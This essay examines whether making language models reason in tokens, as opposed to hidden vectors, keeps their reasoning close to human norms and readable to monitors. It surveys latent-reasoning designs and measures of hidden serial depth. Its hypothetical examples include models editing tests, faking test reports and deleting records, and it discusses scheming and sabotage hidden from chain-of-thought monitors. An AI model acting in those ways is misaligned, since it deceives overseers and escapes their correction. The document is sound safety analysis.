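# Does Decoding to Tokens Keep AI Reasoning Close to Its Pretraining Values?

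## What happens when a model turns a step of reasoning into a word?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token at a time. A token is a word or piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Before answering a hard question, current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down the working of a maths problem. The model writes an intermediate result, which becomes input to the next step. Other designs pass a vector, a long list of numbers, directly from one step to the next instead of writing text. Researchers call this latent reasoning or "neuralese".

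By predicting an enormous body of human text, a model picks up dispositions to judge and act (its pretraining values). According to one hypothesis, having to turn every step into a token keeps the model's later reasoning close to the norms of that text. On this hypothesis, a model that reasoned in vectors would lack this check and would drift away from those norms.

How plausible that is depends partly on how information moves from one step to the next. Picking a token discards most of what the model has just computed at its final layer, but information also reaches later steps by another route, which picking a token doesn't block.

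### One step of generation

Take a model that has written "17 times 6 is" and has to produce the next token. Every token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector that the model learned during training, and the embedding of "is" enters at the bottom of the stack. In each layer, an operation known as attention mixes in information from earlier positions in the text, and a small network then transforms the result. The vector that leaves a layer is a hidden state. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function named softmax converts the scores into probabilities. With hₜ for the final hidden state at position t and W for the matrix, this is the standard step as Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, set it out:

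pₜ = softmax(W hₜ)

Suppose that "102" gets a probability of 0.6 and "112" a probability of 0.3. The model now samples, which means that it picks one token at random according to the probabilities (some systems simply take the likeliest). Computing the probabilities and picking from them together make up decoding. The embedding of the chosen token then enters the bottom of the stack, and the cycle starts again. If u stands for whatever enters at the bottom, x for a token and e(x) for its embedding, the link between two steps is

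uₜ₊₁ = e(xₜ₊₁), with xₜ₊₁ drawn from pₜ

### What the token leaves behind

Once the model picks "102", it discards the runner-up token and the final hidden state. The next step starts from the embedding of "102", which is the same whether the model gave that token a probability of 0.6 or 0.99. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes decoding as compressing the whole final hidden state into one symbol, which carries at most log₂|V| bits, where |V| is the vocabulary size.

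Each step draws on more than the text. During generation, a model keeps a key-value cache of what its layers computed at every earlier position, and attention reads from that cache. The cache may well contain traces of the rejected "112".

A layer can read only what lower layers computed at earlier positions. For layer ℓ at position t, Wang and colleagues give the reachable states as the pairs (t′, ℓ′) with t′ < t and ℓ′ < ℓ. Suppose a model has forty layers, and a partial result forms at layer 20 while the model is writing one token. During the next token, layers 21 to 40 can use that result, but layers 1 to 20 can't. If layer 30 then improves it, only layers 31 to 40 can use the improvement during the token after that. However many tokens the model writes, an unwritten line of thought gets only forty layers of processing in total. The model has to write a conclusion down to send it back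 to layer 1, so that all forty layers can process it.

Forty layers can still do a lot of computation, though. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that passes through no readable intermediate step. It gives upper limits for Google's Gemma 3 models, including 11,662 consecutive elementary operations for the 27-billion-parameter version. How well a model uses that depth depends on its training as well as its architecture. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that models that predict text better before any further training also reason better without writing anything down, and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects more evidence for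 the same link. So if tokens do keep reasoning near human norms, this effect may weaken as models improve, even in models that nobody has redesigned to reason in vectors.

### Four ways round the token

Several designs let more information pass from the model's top layer back to its bottom layer, or reduce how often it needs to do so. In the notation above, they differ mainly in what they feed into the next step.

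| Design | What enters the next step | Does the model pick a token? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | e(xₜ₊₁) | Yes |
| Coconut | hₜ | Not while it reasons in vectors |
| Soft tokens | Σₖ pₜ(k) e(k) | Not until it starts its answer |
| Recurrent depth | e(xₜ₊₁), which then goes through the same layers several times: sᵣ₊₁ = f(sᵣ, u) | Yes |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | (A hₜ) ⊙ σ(B e(xₜ₊₁)) | Yes, and the hidden state enters with it |

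Coconut, the method of Hao and colleagues, is the simplest of these. Between special markers that open and close the latent stretch, the model takes its final hidden state as the next input instead of sampling a token. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small older model, in stages, starting with ordinary written reasoning. At stage k, they replaced each of the first k written steps with a fixed number of vectors and scored the model only on the remaining text. This procedure rewards vectors for helping to predict the later text, whether or not they resemble the steps they replaced. Hao and colleagues consider this an advantage because the model may find better representations than human language offers, but under the hypothesis it is also a reason for worry. The vectors can still be partly read by multiplying them by W to see which tokens they favour.

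A soft token keeps all the probabilities and drops the hidden state. In the example, the next input would be 0.6 times the embedding of "102", plus 0.3 times the embedding of "112", plus small amounts of everything else. *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) applied this to existing models without any training. It avoided Coconut's approach because, in models above roughly seven billion parameters, the final hidden states and the input embeddings usually occupy different spaces, so a hidden state is a poor substitute for an embedding. A weighted average of embeddings stays in the embedding space, and the survey *Reasoning Beyond Language* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes such methods as closely tied to the model's vocabulary.

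Recurrent depth does not change the link between steps. The model runs the same layers more than once before it produces a token. In the table's formula, which follows the primer *Looped Transformers*, s is the state in the loop, r counts the rounds and f is the repeated stack. Raschka gives two examples in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*. Nanbeige4.2-3B sends each token through its 22 blocks twice, for a total of 44 block applications, and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B sends it through 48 blocks four times, for a total of 192. Looping therefore lets a model do more unwritten reasoning before it reaches a limit, but it must still write a token to go beyond that limit.

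This design became controversial in September 2026, when *The Information* reported that OpenAI's Astra model used it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny the recurrence. Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra loops, though OpenAI has not confirmed it. In a shorter note, he adds that looping computes in hidden states before the next token, just as ordinary extra layers do, and does not by itself suppress a written chain of thought. That seems right, so for the hypothesis, a model that loops twice is much like one with twice as many layers. Coconut differs from both because it can reason indefinitely without producing a token.

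The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues introduced in August 2026, is harder to classify. It samples a token at every step and produces normal text, but it also feeds the final hidden state back into the model. The hidden state supplies the content of this feedback, while the token's embedding only sets a gate, which scales each coordinate by a number between 0 and 1. Someone reading the transcript sees ordinary sentences but not the hidden states passed forward alongside them. Wang and colleagues point out that the feedback adds no asymptotic depth, because the longest path through T tokens and L layers is proportional to T × L with or without it. But the feedback creates a path of that order that passes through no tokens, whereas the long path in an ordinary transformer passes through a token at each step.

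Newer work suggests that even the final hidden state omits something useful. In *Attention Latent Feedback*, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared feeding back the outputs of different blocks in two models. The best block came before the last in both (7 of 8 in one, 8 of 10 in the other), but the margins were small and each point came from a single run. The researchers suggest that the top state specialises in predicting the next token, which the next step receives anyway. Their design lets every part of the stack read the deeper layers' outputs from the previous position.

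### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the model outputs probabilities for the next token at every position in a vast corpus, and training adjusts its weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. In symbols, it minimises the sum of −log p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ). The next input always comes from the text, even when the model would have picked a different token, so an ordinary model receives only token embeddings as input throughout pretraining. It also learns to use tokens as people use them, because that helps it predict text that people wrote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a "natural language prior", and it is their main reason for expecting a chain of thought to be readable. Readability is a weaker property than the one in the hypothesis, which is about norms.

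Outcome-based reinforcement learning comes later. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer, and a checker marks the result, for example by running code against its tests or comparing a number with the correct one. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less so. The checker does not grade the reasoning itself. Developers often add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this kind of training as a competing incentive because it rewards a chain of thought for being useful, whether or not a person could follow it. They judged in March 2026 that it still shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining did, but warned that a large increase in scale could change that.

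Choosing a token also limits how training can shape the reasoning. Developers adjust a model's weights by following gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each number would alter the final score. No gradient passes through the choice of a token, so a later step can't send a signal back through the chosen word to adjust the state that produced it. In Coconut, gradients do pass back through the vectors, so training can adjust each one in whatever direction helps the next step. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety group Redwood Research, considers this an especially likely way for reasoning to become hard to monitor. It argues that reinforcement learning on tokens searches mostly among kinds of text that descend from pretraining, while gradients through a vector have no such starting point. This argument is based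 on how the methods work and isn't backed by a measurement. The paper also acknowledges that tokens block gradients only partially, since gradients still flow between positions through attention inside the stack of layers.

### Three things that "drift" can mean

Chen and colleagues warn that without proper supervision latent reasoning may drift and may fail to ensure "ethical controllability". These can be separate problems, because a model can drift in its vectors, its use of words or its values, and evidence about one kind of drift is often poor evidence about another.

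Representational drift occurs when a model's internal vectors move away from the region its training covered. Wang and colleagues observed it in a one-billion-parameter model trained with hidden-state feedback that reached only one token ahead. When they let the feedback run for longer, the prediction error and the step-to-step changes in the hidden state became unstable. Letting the feedback reach two tokens ahead in just 3% of the training batches fixed this without turning the hidden state into a word, and the error then stayed flat through 30 rounds of feedback.

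Semantic drift is a change in what a model uses words to mean. Suppose that reinforcement learning with a bonus for brevity leads a model to write "fine" when it has found a sign error and is about to correct it. A reader who takes the word in its ordinary sense will misunderstand it. Sheffield and colleagues describe an extreme case, a latent reasoning model that encodes its hidden states as ordinary tokens and so appears to reason in natural language. Their definition of outputs rooted in natural language excludes this case, along with Coconut, soft tokens and the full-bandwidth transformer's hidden-state channel. It does not exclude a model whose chain of thought has become illegible through normal reinforcement learning. The definition concerns where the tokens' meanings started, so a model can satisfy it even after its use of them has drifted a long way.

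Value drift is a change in what a model favours, judges acceptable or pursues. For example, a coding model that is rewarded when tests pass might come to treat editing the tests as an acceptable way to finish the job.

Soft tokens change a model's input vectors without necessarily changing anything else. Zhang and colleagues say that blended embeddings are unfamiliar inputs, and that a model that runs on them for too long can collapse into repetition. This is a malfunction rather than a change in values. Partly to prevent it, they end the reasoning early, once the model has been confident for several steps in a row. Before any such collapse, they found the intermediate steps readable and the answers slightly more accurate, without changing any weights. They did not test the models' values, but nothing in their results suggests that these changed.

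The model that writes "fine" for a sign error is the opposite case. All its inputs are embeddings that it processed in pretraining, and it still works toward the correct answer. Its hidden states will have shifted somewhat, as they do after any training, but they need not fall outside the range that occurred in pretraining.

A model's values can change while its prose stays clear. The coding model could write that the tests are too hard and so it will edit them, using every word in its usual sense. Something similar has happened. Hashim recalls OpenAI's 2025 report that reading a model's chain of thought had helped catch misbehaviour during training. That misbehaviour may have reflected a lasting change in values or only a habit confined to a few tasks, but reading the chain of thought worked because the model still used words in a way its overseers could follow.

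## Why would writing out each step keep reasoning close to human norms?

No single paper appears to set out the whole hypothesis, but Ward, Gould and Woodruff come closest in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They suggest that models which reason at length without a chain of thought might drift further from human patterns of thought, because pretraining text would no longer constrain their reasoning. They add that such models would be harder to understand and might be more likely to scheme (feign good behaviour to pursue other aims). They give this as a reason for their measurements but don't test it. Most other writers defend only part of the argument, usually the part about whether people can read what a model writes.

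Put together from several authors, the argument needs five premises:

1. A model that learns to predict human text learns to use tokens as people use them.
2. A model that reasons in tokens has to put any long line of reasoning into them.
3. Later training leaves this use of tokens largely intact.
4. If a model's reasoning steps keep their ordinary human meanings, its judgements and aims stay close to its pretraining values.
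5. Nothing else would do the same for a model that reasons in vectors.

Without the last premise, the argument supports trusting reasoning in words but not distrusting reasoning in vectors. Researchers have written a good deal about meaning and depth, but much less about values.

### How tokens get their human meanings

The natural-language prior of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is based on what a model needs to predict text well. Suppose a training document says "the bridge was down, so we took the ferry." A model that interpreted "down" as "newly painted" would give "ferry" too low a probability, and training would adjust its weights until it stopped making that mistake.

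Brown-Cohen and colleagues give two conditions for expecting people to understand an intermediate step. First, training must have directly optimised the step to imitate human writing or to look good to human judges. Second, other training incentives must be weak. Incentives that push against ordinary usage are worse than unrelated ones.

They caution that the argument covers what a step contains, not how the model got there. Their example is a text diffusion model, which drafts a whole passage at once and then revises it over several passes. If one draft reads "The answer is 8" and the next "The answer is 7", a reader knows that the model changed its best guess but not why. An ordinary chain of thought is more informative because the model also imitates the way people reason on paper. For the hypothesis about norms, this imitation is probably more important than the vocabulary, because a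 page of someone deciding whether to report a colleague contains many more norms than a list of correctly used words.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also concede that the prior doesn't guarantee that reasoning stays close to human norms. People write down experimental results they don't fully understand, so a model could learn patterns from human text that no human has in mind. They expect this effect to be small enough to ignore.

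### What makes a written step count

Sheffield and colleagues wanted a standard that a company could apply before training a model, when there is no chain of thought to read yet. They therefore look at where the tokens in a step got their meanings. A step counts as "natural-language-rooted" if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned to produce output at that point by imitating material that people can understand. This includes code, data files, images and audio, and also the chains of thought of other models, even garbled ones.
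- The step contains only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few markers with a plain purpose, such as the one that ends a text.
- Developers have not rebuilt or trained the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.

They also require that no gradient passes back through the token to adjust the weights, although they think this already follows from the rest.

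Under the second condition, discreteness isn't enough. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo developed a method called abstract chain of thought, in which a model learns to reason in extra tokens that have no human meaning. The model still picks one symbol at a time from a fixed list, as it does in English, but Sheffield and colleagues exclude the method because the new symbols have no history in human text. In an earlier version of the same work, Redwood Research considered a simpler rule that would accept any point where a model outputs only a few bits. That rule would treat invented symbols and English alike, which Redwood thought unfortunate because reasoning in invented symbols could be hard to monitor. So if decoding does keep a model near human norms, it's probably because the tokens have a history in human text, and a model that decoded to a new vocabulary would lose the benefit.

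The two groups start from the same argument but sometimes reach different verdicts. The table's middle column gives the judgement of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and the last column gives that of Sheffield and colleagues.

| Intermediate step | Can people expect to understand it? | Is it rooted in natural language? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought before outcome-based reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
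| Drafts of a diffusion model that passes on only tokens | Yes | Yes |
| Chain of thought after such training | Probably, unless the training grows much larger | Yes, even if it is garbled |
| Soft tokens | Yes | No |
| Coconut's vectors | Perhaps, depending on the training | No |
| Ordinary hidden states | No | No |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept soft tokens, which are mixtures of token embeddings, because they are still built from tokens and the model's training has not changed. They also cite a finding by Wu and colleagues that only a few lines of reasoning matter in practice, so a reader need not untangle many at once. Sheffield and colleagues object that a mixture means something different from a word. A word in the input specifies what comes next in a text, whereas a mixture represents several plausible words at once, and pretraining contained nothing like it. For a model that nobody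 has trained further, Brown-Cohen and colleagues seem to have the better case, since its weights still hold what it learned in pretraining. The objection becomes strong once developers train a model on mixtures, because the model could learn to use the proportions as a code.

### How much reasoning has to pass through words

The argument would matter little if a model could do all its important thinking between one word and the next. To measure the room for this, Sheffield and colleagues adapt the opaque serial depth of Brown-Cohen and colleagues so that only rooted steps count as readable, and they call the result NLS depth. They count consecutive operations, each of which takes two 32-bit numbers and produces one. For a standard transformer with L layers, hidden states of d numbers and a text of S tokens, the depth is roughly

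L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The logarithms come from addition. Adding n numbers in pairs, with all the pairs added at once, takes about log₂ n rounds. Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, hidden states of 1,152 numbers and a maximum text length of 32,768 tokens, which gives 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A detailed count by Redwood Research gives an upper limit of 1,954. Brown-Cohen and colleagues got 4,490 for the same model because they allow only simpler operations, so the two papers' figures are not comparable.

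Writing more doesn't raise this number, even if the model writes summaries for itself or exchanges text with other agents. Reasoning in vectors multiplies it by the number of steps, so a thousand steps of Coconut would have a depth of almost two million in a model the size of Gemma 3 1B.

Among open-weight models that reason in words, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed model had more than twice that. Depth also grows slowly. In open models, it has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use. From this, Redwood Research projects that depth will grow by a factor of about 1.22 a year, doubling every three to four years. At that rate, the deepest open models would take more than twenty years to match the small Coconut model in the example.

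The measure has flaws, which its inventors acknowledge. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 12,200 of the operations come from repeatedly normalising groups of 16 numbers, which involves no learned parameters and can't carry out hidden reasoning. More importantly, depth only sets an upper limit on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out, and models differ in how much they can do within that limit.

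Ward and colleagues directly measured how much models can do without written reasoning. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, questions from 43 benchmarks and used prompts and output formats to stop them from reasoning in writing. They then estimated how long a person needs for the tasks that each model gets right half the time. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes. The figure had doubled roughly once a year since 2019, although the uncertainty on the doubling time is wide (167 to 691 days). If the trend continued, it would reach about 25 minutes by 2030. GPT-6 Astra seems to have reached that level already. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its figure at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though this is a rough estimate, partly because many of the existing tests were too easy for Astra.

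These numbers support the premise that long reasoning needs words, but they also show a problem for the hypothesis. Ward and colleagues think that three minutes may be enough for a model to decide whether to comply with an instruction, or whether its situation looks like a test. It is probably too short for planning a long campaign to gain power. But many value judgements are quick. A model may need ten thousand tokens to work out how to migrate a database, but none to decide to delete the records that get in its way. If words do keep reasoning near human norms, they are more likely to do so for long plans than for the quick choices within them.

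### Other reasons to expect words to hold a model in place

Four further arguments appear in the literature, and they protect against different things.

One reason is that decoding gives the model familiar input. Whatever happened inside the model during the last step, the next step starts from a token embedding that it has processed many times, whereas soft tokens lack this familiarity. This should limit representational drift, but only at the level of individual tokens. A chain of thought that switches between three languages and drops its verbs still consists entirely of familiar tokens, in an order that hardly anyone has ever written.

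The argument from training data bears more directly on norms. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* credits it to James Chua. Internet text and the text that models generate for training both spell out reasoning in natural language, and no comparable body of reasoning in vectors exists. A model therefore starts its later training already good at thinking in words, but would have to learn to think in vectors almost from nothing. Chua was discussing cost and why companies might stay with text, but the same corpus also shows people working out what they ought to do, in judges' opinions, advice columns and the minutes of ethics committees. A model that reasons in words can deliberate in the same way, while one that reasons in vectors has read the same documents but has no examples of such deliberation in vectors.

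Two things weaken this argument. First, developers could pretrain a recurrent model on the same text. The main obstacle is efficiency, because an ordinary transformer can process all the tokens of a training document at once and a recurrent one can't. Second, companies are shifting effort toward later stages of training. According to *13 Arguments*, pretraining used to take about a hundred times more computation than all later training, but the announcement of xAI's Grok 4 seemed to imply that the two had become equal. As models learn more from rewards, their pretraining on human text may matter less.

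*13 Arguments* also tentatively suggests that separate linguistic units are more reliable than continuous thoughts because they help correct errors. A small error in a vector can persist and grow, while a small error in a model's preferences among words often still produces the right word. Whether this amounts to regularization is a separate mathematical question. This error correction protects good and bad choices equally. If a model has come to favour deleting inconvenient records, the word "delete" carries that choice to the next step as reliably as "keep" would have carried the better one.

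The remaining argument is that gradients can't pass through a sampled token. Sheffield and colleagues point out that gradients from later positions also reshape a transformer's middle layers, yet its output stays readable because the same training run scores that output as a prediction of human text. They would even count the token outputs of a full-bandwidth transformer as rooted if its developers had pretrained it on text with the feedback running. The problem with Coconut is that training shapes its vectors to be useful to later steps without scoring them against human writing. On this account, blocking gradients helps keep tokens close to human usage, but continued pressure to imitate people matters more.

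That counts against the premise that later training leaves the use of tokens intact. Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't push a model to keep using tokens as ordinary text does, unless developers add a KL penalty or mix in ordinary text. Redwood Research's criteria don't guard against this, since a garbled chain of thought still meets them. Redwood considered also requiring the text to stay legible, but decided, with only weak confidence, that this was a bad idea because it would give companies a reason to train the chain of thought to look like clean English, whatever the model was really computing.

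### From human meanings to human values

If a model's words keep their ordinary meanings through every stage of training, people can read its reasoning, but that reasoning may still not be good. The argument also depends on the assumption that a model which thinks in human terms will tend to want and approve of what the people behind its training text wanted and approved of.

This idea has some merit. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that a model learns very early in pretraining what people mean by words such as "helpfulness" and "honesty". A model could understand these concepts and not care about them, but Carlsmith thinks that having them from the start makes them more likely to shape the model's motivations.

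*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* relies on a similar idea about long reasoning. It puts the chance of scheming at about 15% for the first AIs able to make alignment research ten times faster, down from a guess of about 25% for 2022. Part of the reduction comes from a belief that the pretraining prior will keep strongly influencing a model's reasoning over many steps. The post therefore treats the prior as a source of good behaviour as well as of readable text. These are one person's probabilities, and the reassurance applies only weakly to vastly superhuman AIs.

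The best case for the missing premise would probably add that writing a thought down brings up what usually accompanies such thoughts in human writing. Suppose a model managing a company's accounts has just written "nobody will notice if the money comes out of the pension fund". In the novels, trial reports and confessions it was trained on, a sentence like that tends to be followed by doubt, discovery or blame. The model has to continue from its own sentence, so what it learned from those texts makes it more likely to raise an objection. A vector that recorded only where the money was and how to move it might not bring up those associations.

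However, human writing also contains justifications for wrongdoing, such as embezzlers' explanations of why they deserved the money. People have planned frauds and massacres in ordinary English, using words in the normal way. A model under pressure to obtain a reward can draw on these excuses as easily as on the objections to them. Reinforcement learning will favour whichever line of argument ends in a rewarded action, whether it is a sound reason or a persuasive rationalisation, and this can happen without any word changing its meaning.

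So the premise is false if it means that ordinary meanings guarantee ordinary values. It is more plausible as a claim about tendencies, though none of these authors measures how strong the tendency is. It also leaves open how much is at stake, since Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motivations could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter.

Some of the apparent support for the premise comes from a different mechanism, human oversight. If overseers can read a model's reasoning, they can notice a bad plan, stop it and correct the training that produced it. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* argues that neuralese is harmful almost entirely because it helps a model hide sophisticated sabotage from monitors. A reply to that post says the proposal doesn't address a separate argument, that neuralese makes scheming more likely. Developers can also train on the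 reasoning itself. A comment on *neuralese is actually probably good for alignment* cites OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which supervises the chain of thought a little and so affects how the model arrives at its answers. Both ways of keeping the model's values in line depend on somebody reading the reasoning, whereas under the original hypothesis decoding to tokens should help even if nobody does.

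*Gradient updates for alignment may not map onto model's reasoning* makes the bolder claim that once a model reasons in a private code, alignment training no longer acts on the structures the model actually uses. The post reports no experiments, and the mechanism looks doubtful. Gradients pass straight through a chain of vectors, so training can act on this reasoning more directly than on reasoning in words. However, developers do lose the ability to see which pieces of reasoning deserve a reward.

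The remaining premise, that nothing else would keep a latent reasoner near human norms, may be the weakest of the five. Carlsmith's point about early concepts concerns pretraining, so it applies equally to a model that learned from human text and switched to vectors afterwards. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the natural-language prior can also pass from one representation to another. Token embeddings get their meanings from human text, so vectors learned purely by imitating those embeddings would inherit the prior, even though they were never turned into words. *Thinking about reasoning models* also allows that pressures other than a human prior might keep intermediate steps benign.

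A latent reasoner built from an ordinary language model therefore starts with the same pretraining values as a copy that reasons in words. Later training could make their values differ. A direct test would train two copies of one base model on the same tasks, with one reasoning in words and the other in vectors, and then compare what each will and won't do.

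## Is decoding to tokens a regularizer in the mathematical sense?

A regularizer is a penalty or constraint in training that favours some solutions over others that do as well or better on the task. A common one penalizes large weights, so that training favours the model with smaller weights when two models have similar scores. For the hypothesis to hold, decoding must not only act as a regularizer but also favour models that judge and act as the base model does.

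Decoding to tokens bundles together several things that researchers can separate:

- **A finite set of symbols.** The next step has to start from one of the embeddings on a list, so it can't start from anything in between.
- **Symbols whose use the model learned in pretraining.** This determines where later training starts. By itself it doesn't limit where training ends.
- **Limited bandwidth.** Each choice from the list can carry only so many bits to the next step.
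- **An explicit penalty for leaving the base model.** This is usually a KL penalty. Decoding doesn't include one, and developers decide whether to add it.

### Rounding removes small errors and keeps large ones

Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, with embeddings 0 and 1. A model starts at 0, and each step adds an error of 0.05. If the model feeds its state straight back in, the errors add up to 0.5 after ten steps, which puts the state halfway between the tokens. If the model instead rounds to the nearest token after every step, the state returns to 0 each time and the errors don't accumulate.

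If a single step adds an error of 0.6, rounding moves the state to 1. After that, rounding removes small errors around 1, just as it previously did around 0. Rounding always moves the state to the nearest token, which may not be the one it started from.

Real language models sample tokens instead of rounding to the nearest one, so they can produce an unwanted token even without any numerical error. Sampling therefore replaces small errors that add up with rarer errors that each change a whole token. If the chance of an unwanted token were one in a thousand at each step, a chain of 1,000 tokens would contain at least one 63% of the time.

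*Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (Altabaa, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment close to the two-token example. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to solve networks of linked sums, in which each variable depends on earlier ones and all arithmetic is modulo 23. The training problems had up to 32 variables and the test problems up to 128. An answer counted only if the model got every variable right.

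Altabaa and colleagues compared two designs that run the same layers repeatedly. One passed vectors from round to round. The other replaced each vector with the best-matching discrete code after every round and started the next round from that code's embedding. Both were trained on the correct intermediate values for each round. The vector version got slowly worse as the problems grew, which the researchers attribute to noise building up until the vectors left the region that training had covered. The code version did much better, and it became nearly perfect at every size once the researchers also corrupted some of the codes during training, so that the model learned to notice and repair wrong values. This fits the two-token example, since rounding can't repair a value that is already wrong.

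This is good evidence that a finite set of symbols can limit representational drift. But the researchers designed the symbols for the task, with separate slots for things such as a variable's name and its value, so the symbols had no history in human text. Discreteness alone was also not enough, because a model that wrote out its working in ordinary tokens failed beyond about 40 variables, fewer than the version with vectors could handle.

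### How much fits through a token

A choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. A vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold at most 65,536 bits, about as many as 3,900 such tokens. Text is partly predictable, so most tokens carry much less than their limit. For example, if a model gives three candidates probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its choice carries about 1.3 bits.

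A limit like this can regularize in the ordinary statistical sense. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, studied networks made of several components and forced the components to exchange codes from a shared list. They split each message into G segments and replaced each segment with the nearest of L learned codes. They then proved a limit on how far performance measured on n examples can differ from true average performance on data of the same kind. Apart from a small term for the confidence level, the limit with codes grows with

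√(G ln L / 2n)

For unrestricted vectors of m numbers, m ln(4√(nm)) replaces G ln L, and there is an additional term for sensitivity to noise. Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with 15 segments (G) and 30 codes (L), which make G ln L about 51. With vectors of 100,000 numbers and 10,000 examples (n), m ln(4√(nm)) is about 1.2 million. In their experiments, codes also helped transformers, graph networks and modular recurrent networks perform better on unfamiliar kinds of input.

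G ln L is the logarithm of the number of possible messages, so it measures bandwidth. For a chain of thought, G is the number of tokens, so bandwidth grows as the model writes. A chain of 1,000 tokens can carry about 16,600 bits, and a chain of 4,000 can carry more than the vector of 4,096 numbers. *Adaptive Discrete Communication Bottlenecks with Dynamic Vector Quantization* (2022) describes the best bottleneck as the tightest one that still lets a model fit its training data, and predicts that it will vary from input to input. A reasoning model that writes more on harder problems also varies its bottleneck, but nothing keeps that bottleneck tight unless developers penalize length.

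In the transformers from the 2021 experiments, information could also bypass the codes. Liu and colleagues replaced only the output of attention in the last two layers with codes, then added it to a vector they left continuous. Similarly, information can bypass the tokens in ordinary decoding, because attention can still read the hidden states of earlier positions.

A bandwidth limit makes it harder to pass on a large, intricate state, but it doesn't select for good values, because bad plans can be short. "Skip the slow tests and report a pass" takes about ten tokens, or at most 166 bits, and fits within the limit as easily as "Run the slow tests and report the result."

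### Discrete codes that are not words

If most of the benefit came from having a finite list of tokens, invented symbols should work about as well as English. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) tested this with a method called abstract chain of thought. It added 64 new tokens with random embeddings to existing models, which had to reason in a sequence of these tokens, at most 128 long, before answering in normal text.

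The models first had to learn how to use the new tokens. In the first phase, each training example contained a question, a written chain of thought, a string of new tokens and the answer. The models could use the written reasoning when producing the new tokens, but only the question and the new tokens when producing the answer, so they had to move useful information into the new tokens. In the next phase, the researchers removed the written reasoning, and the models practised producing the new tokens from the question alone. After three rounds of this, the researchers trained the models with reinforcement learning, using another language model to grade the results.

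On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model got 90.8% right this way, using an average of 144 tokens per problem, including the answer. After similar training in written reasoning, the same model got 92.6% right but used an average of 1,671 tokens. The order of the invented tokens mattered. Shuffling them lowered the score by 7.8 points, compared with 11 points for shuffling the turns of a written chain. A few of the new tokens became very common while most stayed rare, as words do in human languages.

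In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tied their codes more closely to text. They turned written reasoning into images, compressed the images with a model built to read documents, and sorted the results into 10,000 codes. A language model then learned to produce these codes before its answer. On a set of school maths problems, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 62.2% using about six or seven codes per problem. Coconut scored 16.9%, the best continuous method in the comparison scored 40.0%, and written reasoning scored 83.1%.

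Chang and colleagues credit the discrete codes with preventing drift. This is plausible, but their comparison doesn't isolate discreteness, because they took the other methods' scores from earlier papers and their own method also differs in its rewards and in how it compresses reasoning. Tying the codes to language clearly helped. In a closely related model, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 49.6% when they skipped the stage that fits the codes to text, and to 59.6% when they removed a reward for codes that translate back into useful reasoning. The translations were rough. In one, a woman named Eliza became "Ethan", and in another, metres became miles.

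The table shows how these designs separate the ingredients of decoding. The bit counts assume the vocabulary and vector sizes used above.

| How the model reasons | Finite set of symbols? | Did pretraining teach their use? | Most bits per step | Penalty in reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words, without a KL penalty | Yes | Yes | 16.6 | None |
| Words, with a KL penalty | Yes | Yes | 16.6 | For leaving a chosen reference model |
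| The 64 new tokens | Yes | No | 6 | For leaving the model that already uses the new tokens |
| The 10,000 codes from images | Yes | No, but later training fits them to text | 13.3 | For leaving a reference model |
| Coconut | No | No | 65,536 | None; it doesn't use reinforcement learning |

The 64 new tokens are a stricter constraint than English by the first and third ingredients, since the list is shorter and each choice carries fewer bits. Yet the model no longer reasons in human language. Its accuracy on the maths problems fell by less than two points, so a reward for correct answers would do little to push it back. *Token Assorted* (2025) uses a hybrid, replacing only part of a written chain of thought with learned codes and leaving the rest in words. None of these studies measured whether a model's values changed along with its symbols.

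### A penalty for leaving the base model

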